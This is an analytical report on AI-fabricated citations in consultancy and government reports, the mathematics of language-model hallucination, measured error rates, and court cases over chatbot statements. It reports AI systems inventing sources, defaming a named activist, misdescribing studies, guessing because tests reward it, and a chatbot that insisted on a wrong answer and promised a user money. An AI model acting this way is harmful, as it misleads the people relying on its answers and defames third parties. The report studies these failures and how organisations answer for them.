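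Deloitte Canada responded the same way in November 2025. It told The Independent that it "firmly stands behind the recommendations" in the Newfoundland health plan and that its citation corrections "do not impact the report findings". Again, the firm gave this assurance before finishing its checks. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI errors* quotes a health department spokesman as saying that Deloitte had acknowledged four incorrect citations and stood by its conclusions. The firm was still promising a full review of the rest.

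Deloitte's Canadian firm did not say when its staff had used AI. It said they had "selectively used" it "to support a small number of research citations". The invented papers may have shaped the advice on retention payments, recruitment and virtual care, or staff may have written that advice without them and added the citations later. In either case, Deloitte could defend the claim that incentives save money by producing a real study or calculation.

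### The White House and "formatting issues"

In May 2025 the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) Commission, led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a 72-page report that criticised the US food supply, pesticides and prescription drugs. It cited over 500 studies, and the news organisation NOTUS found that seven of them apparently did not exist. The same day, 29 May, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the government would update the report but that the problem "does not negate the substance" (Seitz, 2025, *MAHA report with non-existent sources had 'formatting issues,' White House says*).

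This was partly true, since formatting can break a link, drop an author or garble an issue number, and dozens of the citations had faults of that kind. An official at Deloitte's Australian client had also listed the draft's broken links under "formatting issues", before the client knew of any invented source.

Reformatting a reference list cannot fix a citation to a paper that its supposed author never wrote, or a false account of what a real study measured. The MAHA report cited research by Mariana Figueiro on screen time and children's sleep. Dolby's *The White House Blames ‘Formatting Issues’ for the MAHA Report’s Citation Problems* reports that Figueiro told NOTUS the participants were college students and the report had named the wrong journal. Fortune (2025) quotes another researcher as saying that her team's review compared antidepressants with one another and with placebo, and did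 not look at psychotherapy.

These misreadings do not prove that an AI system wrote any of the report, since people misread studies too. When a reporter asked about AI, Leavitt said "I can't speak to that" and referred the question to the health department, which did not respond to NOTUS. Kennedy would not disclose who wrote the report. The writers' drafts and notes would show where the seven studies came from.

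Deloitte first gave its Australian client a similar explanation. Rishniw recalled that the firm had blamed the errors on "poorly transcribed citations and references". But the citations to the Crawford books could not have been transcription errors, because the books did not exist.

### Guidelines, and work that nobody commissioned

KPMG withdrew its customer-experience report in June 2026 and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published. A spokesperson added that "we expect all our people to follow our guidelines" on AI, which include having people validate content and verify sources. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* prints the statement in full. KPMG did not say that anyone had used AI or that an employee had broken the rules, though a reader will probably infer that one did.

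PwC Middle East used nearly the same words. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* quotes the firm as saying that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations" and had quality controls "we expect all our people to adhere to". "Limited" is fair if it refers to the four citations that GPTZero classed as hallucinations, but less so if it includes the other weak sources, such as a teenage blogger's post that PwC cited for an automation project at the bank JPMorgan. A better citation can support the Citizen Pulse claims only if the four governments really were customers.

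To judge the guidelines explanation, an outsider would need the guidelines as they stood, the name of whoever was responsible for checking, and a record that the check took place. KPMG's reference list offers a little indirect evidence. GPTZero noticed that nine consecutive endnotes, 32 to 40, are formatted differently from the rest. They include four of the five citations it judged accurate and none of the 16 it called hallucinations. Either somebody edited that batch or a better tool produced it. The other 36 endnotes repeat the same kinds of mistake, which one careless person could have made. But somebody also approved the report for publication, and GPTZero's investigators suspect that nobody at KPMG double-checked the report.

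Guidelines are also weaker evidence of good practice if a firm does not monitor what happens under them. Paoli notes that in June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates accountants in the UK, warned that the Big Four were failing to monitor how AI affected the quality of their audits. That warning concerned audits, where the stakes are higher and the rules stricter than for marketing reports. Sullivan & Cromwell was more forthcoming than either firm when it told a judge that its staff had not followed its policies.

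EY Canada responded in May 2026 that its loyalty-fraud study had no connection to work for any EY client. The firm said it was "reviewing the circumstances" of publication and mentioned an "organisation-wide commitment to the responsible use of AI", according to Going Concern, citing the Financial Times. There is no reason to doubt the statement about clients, but it does not address use of the study by EY's own consultants, who had reportedly drawn on it. Their slides and proposals would show whether the invented figures reached anyone deciding what to buy.

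### Blaming a person instead of the software

Accenture blamed human error rather than AI for the mistakes in its paper on African farming, and said it had found no evidence that AI had caused them, Tech Times UK reports. This could well be true, but the value of "no evidence" depends on whether anyone checked the obvious places, the authors' search histories and notes. A sincere denial can be mistaken, as when the chief of West Midlands Police believed his force did not use AI.

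"Human error" and "AI error" can describe the same event, since a person has to paste in the false reference or let it through. Deloitte confirmed in a letter of 2 September that generative AI tools "had resulted in inaccurate outputs", while its internal review reportedly attributed the problem to human error. The Labor senator Deborah O'Neill also blamed people, saying "Deloitte has a human intelligence problem", as quoted by HCAMag.

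A firm that blames an employee can discipline that person and keep its tools and procedures as they are, but blaming the software invites questions about every other document prepared with it.

### Who says that every language model does this?

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in October 2025. He alleged that its AI tools had invented damaging stories about him, including that he had been accused of raping a minor. Google spokesperson José Castañeda replied that "hallucinations are a well-known issue for all LLMs" (large language models), and that Google discloses the problem and works hard to minimise it, according to Insurance Journal's *Conservative Activist Sues Google Over AI-Generated Statements* (2025).

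Google repeated the point at least twice. Castañeda made it in a social media post, reproduced by PPC Land, that began "We know LLMs aren't perfect". At a Senate hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked about a false story that Gemma, another Google model, had generated about Starbuck. According to Blackburn's letter to Google's chief executive, Google vice president Markham Erickson answered that hallucinations were a known issue and that the company was "working hard to mitigate them".

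Of the eight organisations in the table, only Google argued that fabrication is inherent to the technology. Google builds the models and runs the chatbot, so it spoke as both provider and deployer. None of the organisations that had used someone else's model in a report made this argument. Three of them (both Deloitte firms and the White House) said the substance was sound, and three more (KPMG, PwC and EY) pointed to their policies or commitments on AI. These are prominent cases that journalists chose to pursue, so the proportions are a rough guide at best. Firms may also argue differently in private letters to clients or insurers.

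Two deployers came close to claiming that the technology made their errors unavoidable. Steven Feldman, the lawyer whose client lost its case, blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms" for his false citations. But he was denying intent, and did not claim that no lawyer could have avoided the errors. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had trained its staff in "the limitations of the technology" and in checking every output against its source. This is an awkward defence, because it shows that the staff knew what could go wrong.

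Consultancies probably also have a commercial reason to avoid saying plainly that all large language models make things up, because the Big Four sell advice on using AI. In September 2025 Deloitte said it would invest $3 billion in generative AI by 2030. On 6 October, a day after news of the Australian refund, Anthropic announced that more than 470,000 Deloitte staff would get access to its Claude models. Such a statement would have clashed with both announcements. Google risks less by saying "all LLMs", because the phrase also covers its competitors' models.

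### What else Google argued

Castañeda also said that most of Starbuck's claims concerned Bard, an earlier chatbot, and that Google had worked to address those errors in 2023. This explanation does not cover all the claims. OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026) lists two later models, Gemini and Gemma, among the systems in the suit, which a Delaware court has allowed to proceed. If those models produced similar stories, Google's work in 2023 was not enough to prevent them.

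He also put some of the responsibility on users, saying that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading". In November 2025 Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck's claims resulted from misuse of its tools (Gülen, 2025, *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case*). That argument depends on the prompts. A false accusation in reply to a plain question about who Starbuck is would count heavily against Google, while one that appeared only after a string of leading questions would support it.

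ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that Starbuck's suit quotes a Gemini answer describing the model's "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him. A model generates text about itself in the same way as text about anything else, so the answer is weak evidence of how often it fabricates.

Google also says it discloses the risk, and it is easy enough to check what a notice said, where it appeared and whether a user would have read it before the answer. But Starbuck's complaint is about answers that described him, so it does not depend on his having trusted the chatbot, and a notice on the screen does not help someone whom other people are reading about.

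A warning about AI can also cover a different use from the one that went wrong. Deloitte had warned its Australian client about the risks of using AI to analyse code, but not about using it on the footnotes.

### Early caution and later admissions

Some of these statements look worse now than they did when they were made. The Australian department gave Deloitte about four hours from first contact, until the close of business, to provide "a response and assurance". Lawyers usually advise a firm in that position to admit little, because the firm may be wrong about the cause and a client may later quote its words in a claim. EY and KPMG kept to that advice when they said they were reviewing the circumstances. Deloitte vouched for the content of works it had not found, when it could have said that it was checking the references.

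Deloitte's apologies also changed. Natalie James, the head of the department, told senators on 9 October that the firm had failed to apologise. According to Media Dragon, she corrected this in December: Deloitte had apologised on 22 August, but only for "inconvenience". In a letter of 14 October, however, its chief executive accepted that the report "did not meet the quality standards that you would rightly expect".

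Others accepted fault sooner, as Michael Roberts did over the Hawaiʻi energy report. Deloitte Canada defended its recommendations and, in the same statement, called itself "fully responsible for the quality of our work, including the accuracy of report citations".

An organisation can take responsibility for one report without showing that its others are sound. On 27 October 2025 the Australian finance department asked Deloitte whether other clients had raised similar concerns about AI, and what the firm had done to ensure that the same errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere".

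## Is fabrication inherent to language models, and would that be an excuse?

When a Google spokesman answered Robby Starbuck's lawsuit by calling hallucinations a well-known issue for all large language models, he left his audience to supply the rest of the argument. Written out in full, the inevitability argument goes:

1. Language models always fabricate at some rate.
2. Nobody is at fault for something that nobody can prevent.
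3. Therefore an organisation is not at fault when a language model it uses fabricates something.

The mathematical proofs about fabrication in language models are narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Several papers seem to establish that models always fabricate, and two have titles that state this without qualification.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. They assumed unrealistically favourable conditions, in which every document is true and contains at most one fact, the world never changes, and the model writes without a prompt.

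Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, and not facts that can be worked out from a rule, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the claims it produces with a given probability appear about that often in real text. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

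Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 documents that each state one fact, and 2,000 of those facts appear in only one document. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next document from the same source contains a new fact at about 2,000 in 10,000, or 20%. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, just as there are hundreds of possible wrong birthdays for each person's correct one, so almost all of the 20% goes to false statements.

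Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99% probability, a model's hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear only once in its training data, minus the model's miscalibration and two corrections. The first correction is tiny when possible falsehoods far outnumber facts. The second is 7 divided by the square root of the number of training documents, or 0.7 percentage points for a million documents. The proof assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others.

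This does little to help organisations that delivered invented references. People publish articles to be read, so a real article usually appears in many bibliographies, catalogues and CVs, and facts that appear many times do not raise the bound. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason a model must invent publications, and they suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. They also find no clear statistical reason for a model to misreport a document the user supplied, because comparing the output with the document would expose the mistake. The theorem therefore does not cover Deloitte's invented books or the task of shortening a summary of the Amato case.

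The theorem applies better to obscure facts. The number of bus routes a county withdrew in March 2024 might well appear in only one set of council minutes, and a minor trial ruling might also appear only once.

Even there, a client would define "hallucination" differently. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper that uses the same framework, explains that a "fact" is anything the source of the training documents can contain, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. McKinsey never published the report that EY cited, but by the same definition the report would count as a fact for a model trained on the earlier blog post that cited it.

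Kalai and Vempala themselves warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Developers train models further after pretraining, which can reduce hallucinations but make the models less well calibrated.

### A question that every model gets wrong

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a broader claim using a different argument. They treat a language model as a computer program that returns one answer to each question, and they assume that every question has exactly one correct answer. In their definition, a model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of its training.

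Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method with which the mathematician Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models down the side of a table and all the questions along the top, and fill in the answers. Then go down the diagonal and define each correct answer as something other than the one in the table. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it looks like this:

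| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model B | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| "Correct" answer | No | Yes | No |

Model A is wrong on question 1, B on question 2 and C on question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list of models, however their developers designed or trained them. If each correct answer also differs from the answers of every model higher in the table, every model makes infinitely many mistakes. That version needs questions with more than two possible answers.

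In this proof, Xu and colleagues start with the models and then define the correct answers so that the models get them wrong. This does not show that a model must fail on any question a client would ask. They do give some natural examples, but these are tasks that require enormous amounts of computation, such as listing every string of a given length. Checking whether Lisa Burton Crawford wrote a particular book requires very little. They acknowledge that their theory does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing ability, and most of the errors in this report are of that kind.

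The theorem also applies only to models that learn solely from examples of questions and answers, so it does not cover a model that can get information from a database or search engine. Such a model may still use that information incorrectly.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof but deny that it explains any practical failure. A model can make infinitely many mistakes and still almost never make one in use, for example if it errs only on questions longer than a million words. They prove that the probability of a hallucination can be brought as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the questions tend to be. They therefore attribute a real model's failures to its data or its algorithm.

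The proof depends on having enough data, which may be more than any company can collect, so it isn't evidence that today's products rarely fabricate. But it does mean that the diagonal argument can't excuse a particular false footnote.

People who believe hallucination is inevitable have generally concluded that models need more supervision. Xu and colleagues say models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without aids such as outside knowledge and human control. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats their result as a reason to use external sources and human intervention.

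### What if the model can say "I don't know"?

A model that declines to answer has not fabricated anything. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this possibility and for prompts, both of which the 2023 theorem left out.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing with a simpler task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors when half are valid and half are random errors. A language model can be used for the sorting by accepting every statement it gives more than a certain probability. The paper proves that a pretrained model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, minus its miscalibration and a term that is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model cannot sort the ones it has not seen, so it will also get them wrong when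 it writes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, then according to the paper, a pretrained model can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

However, Kalai and colleagues write that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been through pretraining. They describe a simple program that would never fabricate, because it would answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. The bound does not apply to this program because it is not calibrated. Its replies look nothing like ordinary text, in which people mostly state things. Such a program would be useless for a report on bus subsidies, so the practical question is how many answers a user would give up to avoid false ones.

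Current models decline to answer too rarely. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers blame such guessing on the tests developers use to compare and improve models. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

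"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that test questions state the penalty for a wrong answer. The test sets a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

A model that is right with probability p then scores p − 3(1−p) on average, which simplifies to 4p − 3, so guessing raises the average score only if p is above the 0.75 threshold. The paper mistakenly gives the penalty for this case as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would reward any guess with more than a 67% chance of being right.

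| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary test) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The rule helps only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. It also blocks some correct answers, because a model with a 90% threshold would withhold answers it is 80% confident in, and most of those would have been right.

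*Commit or Abstain?* measured this trade-off with 5,314 questions built from American court opinions. Each question asked which of several holdings a cited case stood for, and in 1,670 of them the correct holding was missing, so the right response was "none of these". Six text-generating models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But Jev also declined to answer 26% of the questions that had a correct holding, while none of the six declined more than 8%. The six were mostly small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models may do better.

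The best of the six models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of all questions. Accepting its answer only when a second model agreed cut this to 9.4%, but raised the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%. The paper argues that the lawyer or firm should choose between these risks, because only they know how much harm a wrong citation would do in their matter. A firm that can make this choice has some control over its error rate, even if it later calls the errors inevitable.

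### How often do current models fabricate?

Liu and colleagues compared eight generations of ChatGPT, each of which had at some point been the default model for free users. They gave each model the same 92 requests for legal documents similar to filings in which courts had found fabricated citations. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations in legal databases.

Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, a statistically significant increase.

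Newer models cite less famous cases, which appear less often in the training data, but that cannot explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o. GPT-4o cited the least famous cases of any model and had the lowest error rate. The median case it cited had 105 citations from other cases, compared with over 500 for GPT-3.5.

A report with 140 references would contain about two invented ones at the GPT-4o rate and nine at the GPT-5.1 rate. This is only an illustration, since rates will differ for other subjects and tools, and OpenAI has released newer models since the experiment.

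Models that usually get a question right can still fail when somebody asks it again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question.

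These figures do not measure how often models invent sources. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But the figures are a warning to any firm that stops checking a tool's references after finding no mistakes in the first few.

These tests support the claim that models always fabricate at some rate, at least for the products that organisations use now. The theorems do not show that this must remain true. The rate also varies by a factor of about 20 between versions of ChatGPT given the same requests, so an organisation can affect it by choosing its tools carefully.

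### An error in a draft and an error in a deliverable

The client's complaint is that an invented article was still in the finished report. A consultancy may be unable to stop a model from putting such an article in a draft, and it seems fair that nobody should take the blame for something nobody could prevent. But the inevitability argument wrongly applies this principle to the finished report.

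Several things have to go wrong between a model inventing a reference and a client receiving it. Suppose 7% of the references in a draft are invented and the firm's existence check misses one invention in 20. Then about 0.35% of the references in the deliverable will be false, which is roughly one false reference for every two reports of 140 references. The model largely determines how many references are invented, but the firm determines what share of them its check misses. In *Mata*, Peter LoDuca read the filing for style and opened none of the cases, so his review could not have caught any of the inventions.

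Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as her main example when she wrote about the excuse that software bugs are unavoidable. This radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between 1985 and 1987. An older model, the Therac-20, had one of the same bugs, but because it also had hardware interlocks, the bug blew fuses and injured no one. Even if bugs were unavoidable in a program of that kind, the manufacturer chose to leave the interlocks out of the Therac-25 and rely on software.

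Checking that each cited source exists stops an invented reference, however it got into the draft. Deloitte, KPMG and the lawyers in *Mata* all had time to do this before delivery.

A customer-service chatbot is a harder case because nobody checks its answers before they are sent, so some false answers will reach customers. A company that knows this has a reason to keep the chatbot away from questions where a wrong answer would cost the customer money. It can hardly use the lack of a check as an excuse, since it chose to offer the service without one.

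The argument is strongest for a provider such as Google, which cannot have a person read every answer its models give to the public. But a provider can influence how readily a model declines to answer. Google could support its defence by showing that the models could have avoided the false stories about Starbuck only by refusing a large share of harmless questions about people. Saying that all language models hallucinate does not show this.

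### Does knowing about the risk make it an excuse?

Anyone who calls hallucinations a well-known issue admits to knowing about them. In most other fields, knowing about a problem would make the failure to guard against it less excusable. A restaurant that knows some chicken carries salmonella has more reason to cook it properly, and customers who fell ill would not accept the excuse that salmonella is common.

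In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to lawyers. They argue that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk, which undermines the defence that AI is a "black box" whose failures come as a surprise. A lawyer who can foresee false citations has a duty to check for them.

Restrepo and colleagues base part of their case on a simplified model of how a language model processes text. It represents facts, sound law, unsettled legal questions and falsehoods with three numbers each. In a worked example based on *Mata*, it produces six correct pieces of legal reasoning and then switches to an invented case. Because they assigned the numbers themselves, the example shows how such a switch could happen but cannot predict when a real model will make one. The measured error rates are enough to support their argument about foreseeability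 without the example. They also accept that courts can punish lawyers for unverified citations under existing rules, without any theory of why the model failed.

How much checking a known risk requires depends on the likely harm and the cost of the check. Australian officials went through 185 footnotes in Deloitte's two documents. If Deloitte had spent five minutes opening each source, the work would have taken a little over 15 hours. At an assumed A$500 an hour, that would have cost about A$7,700, or 8% of the A$97,587 Deloitte later repaid. The check would have paid for itself if it had lowered the chance of such a refund by eight percentage points, even without counting any harm to the client or to Deloitte's reputation. Checking whether each source supported the claim it was cited for would have cost more.

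The inevitability argument also does not help organisations that did not know models fabricate, because they cannot have relied on that fact when deciding how carefully to check. Steven Schwartz, for example, testified that he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. That was easier to believe in early 2023 than it is now, and it may lessen the blame for the first filing.

### Blaming the nearest person

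Blaming the employee who used the software instead can also be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's examples, which include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, blaming the human operators protected the system's reputation.

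The comparison fits some of the people in these cases better than others. The Air France pilots had little more than four minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the crash. An analyst with an invented reference usually has days, and can check it by trying to open the article. LoDuca had the cases' names and citations and could have asked for help finding them, so neither he nor the analyst was helpless in the way Elish describes.

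But a firm can leave its staff unable to check AI output properly. Suppose a consultancy tells its analysts to use AI, halves the time allowed for each report, and sends the partner 140 footnotes on the afternoon the report is due. The partner signs, and the firm later blames "human error". To decide whether that is fair, a client could ask whether the partner had enough time, access to the sources and the authority to delay delivery. If not, most of the fault belongs to whoever set those conditions, not to the model.

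A firm that blames its software (Nissenbaum's scapegoat) or a junior analyst (Elish's crumple zone) can avoid explaining why it planned the work without a proper check.

The provider may also deserve some blame, for example if it advertised a research tool as free of hallucinations, but this does not necessarily reduce the firm's share. Two drivers can both be at fault for a collision, and the passenger may have a complaint against each.

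### Which errors could a careful firm still excuse?

The best reply to all this is that no process catches every error, so a client who expects perfection will be disappointed however the firm does the work. Liu and colleagues ran an automated checker on briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before such models existed, and it found several citation errors. Even the checker's best version missed some of the errors that Liu and colleagues had planted in a separate set of excerpts. It caught 84.4% of them overall, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers.

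This reply is sound, but it excuses only the errors that remain after a competent check. For a similar reason, Nissenbaum wanted the software industry to adopt a clear standard of care. Without one, nobody can tell whether a failure was caused by poor practice or happened despite good practice, so any developer can claim the latter.

To be excused for a false statement in a report, the firm would have to show that someone with enough time and the right sources checked the final version for that kind of error. In the bus report, the analyst and an independent reviewer might both read Hughes's 2019 article and misunderstand an ambiguous table. Or they might correctly report a figure from a published study whose author had made up the data. The client would still have a wrong report, but the firm could fairly say it had done what a careful firm does.

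A language model's tendency to fabricate rarely excuses citing a non-existent book, because a catalogue search or an email to the supposed author would usually expose the error. It does not excuse Michael Roberts's reversed price trend either, because he accepted the assistant's summary without checking it.

The number of errors also strongly suggests that nobody tried to find many of the cited works, whatever the model's error rate. If the dozen works that Australian officials could not find were all inventions that had survived a check that misses one in 20, Deloitte's draft would have contained about 240 inventions, more than the number of footnotes in the two documents. Even a check that missed one in five would imply about 60.

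A client might also agree to take an unchecked AI draft at a lower price. The client's acceptance of the risk could then excuse the firm, but only if the firm had explained that risk.

Even a firm with a good excuse remains accountable to the client. If the ministry finds a mistake that no reasonable check would have caught, it may have no grounds to blame the consultancy, but it can still expect the firm to correct the report and check its other work for the same fault.

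## Have courts, contracts and insurers accepted the excuse?

Courts have mostly considered the excuse in disputes about chatbots, whose false answers reach readers unchecked. Companies that put a chatbot on their own website have lost the best-known cases. Model developers have won in the United States and China but lost in Germany. No court appears to have ruled on whether a consultancy was negligent in giving a client a report with invented sources, so the chatbot cases are the closest guide.

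### Air Canada's refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of buying the ticket. Its answer linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction six days later, but the airline refused to pay. An airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

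Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result.

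Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline did not explain this argument, and Rivers interpreted it as a claim that the chatbot was, in a much-quoted phrase, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one against the other.

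Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Two addition errors in the decision seem to have reduced Moffatt's award by C$20.

The decision carries little authority. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The case may not involve a fabricated output. Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may have written the bad advice. Air Canada also gave Rivers no evidence of what it had done to keep the chatbot accurate. A company with records of thorough testing could make a better case.

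### The clinic and its imaginary specialists

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, decided a clearer case of fabrication on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify, which sells cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website. In April 2025 somebody asked it whether the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were, and when asked further questions it gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the company and later published the judgment.

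Aesthetify's defence came close to the inevitability argument. The company said the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so its answers did not reflect any human decision. It also said it could not have foreseen the error, because a contractor had trained the chatbot only on Aesthetify's web pages and FAQs, which contained no false titles. It also argued that customers know AI makes mistakes.

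The court in Hamm held that the chatbot's answers were Aesthetify's own conduct. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already taken the same view of software that assembles contracts without human involvement, and the Hamm judges saw no important legal difference between that software and the chatbot. Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could control what it said. After the complaint, the company instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "specialist", and added a filter to block the word in the chatbot's answers.

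The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if the association had needed to prove a breach of duty. People considering cosmetic surgery want to know how well qualified the surgeon is, so the company should have realised that a chatbot might hallucinate an answer. It could have made the same changes before launch. This reasoning relies partly on hindsight, because a filter is much easier to write once someone has found the error, but any clinic should expect questions about its surgeons' qualifications. The judges did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with leading questions, as Google says Starbuck did.

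They also rejected the claim that customers distrust chatbots. They thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify was unlikely to have installed a chatbot if it had thought otherwise.

The association did not have to show that any patient had lost money. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, set a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and awarded the association €260 for the cost of its warning letter. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes this case and *Moffatt* as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

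### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

On 19 May 2025 a Georgia state court dismissed a defamation lawsuit over a statement by ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes it as apparently the first lawsuit over a defamatory statement by a chatbot. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in another lawsuit. ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, of fraud and embezzlement, but that lawsuit had nothing to do with him.

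A statement can defame someone only if its readers would take it as fact. Judge Tracie Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's summary as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her as saying that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that Riehl admitted he had not believed the summary. Since he was its only reader, it can hardly have damaged Walters's reputation.

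Walters also had to show that OpenAI was at fault. According to BigLaw Reporter's *OpenAI wins landmark defamation case over ChatGPT's alleged false output*, he had no evidence of negligence, because OpenAI works to reduce hallucinations and warns users about them. That article largely repeats OpenAI's lawyers' account, so it is weak evidence of how closely the judge examined the company's precautions.

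A ruling by one state trial court does not bind other courts, and the facts of this case were unusually favorable to OpenAI. Riehl was a journalist with professional reasons to check a summary, and he doubted this one. A developer would find it much harder to defend a case in which an employer asked a chatbot about a job applicant, believed a false accusation and rejected the applicant.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

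In June 2025, a chatbot gave the wrong location for a campus to a Chinese user surnamed Liang, who was researching universities for a sibling's application (Li, 2026, *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*). When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the company behind the chatbot there for 9,999 yuan and lost in December 2025.

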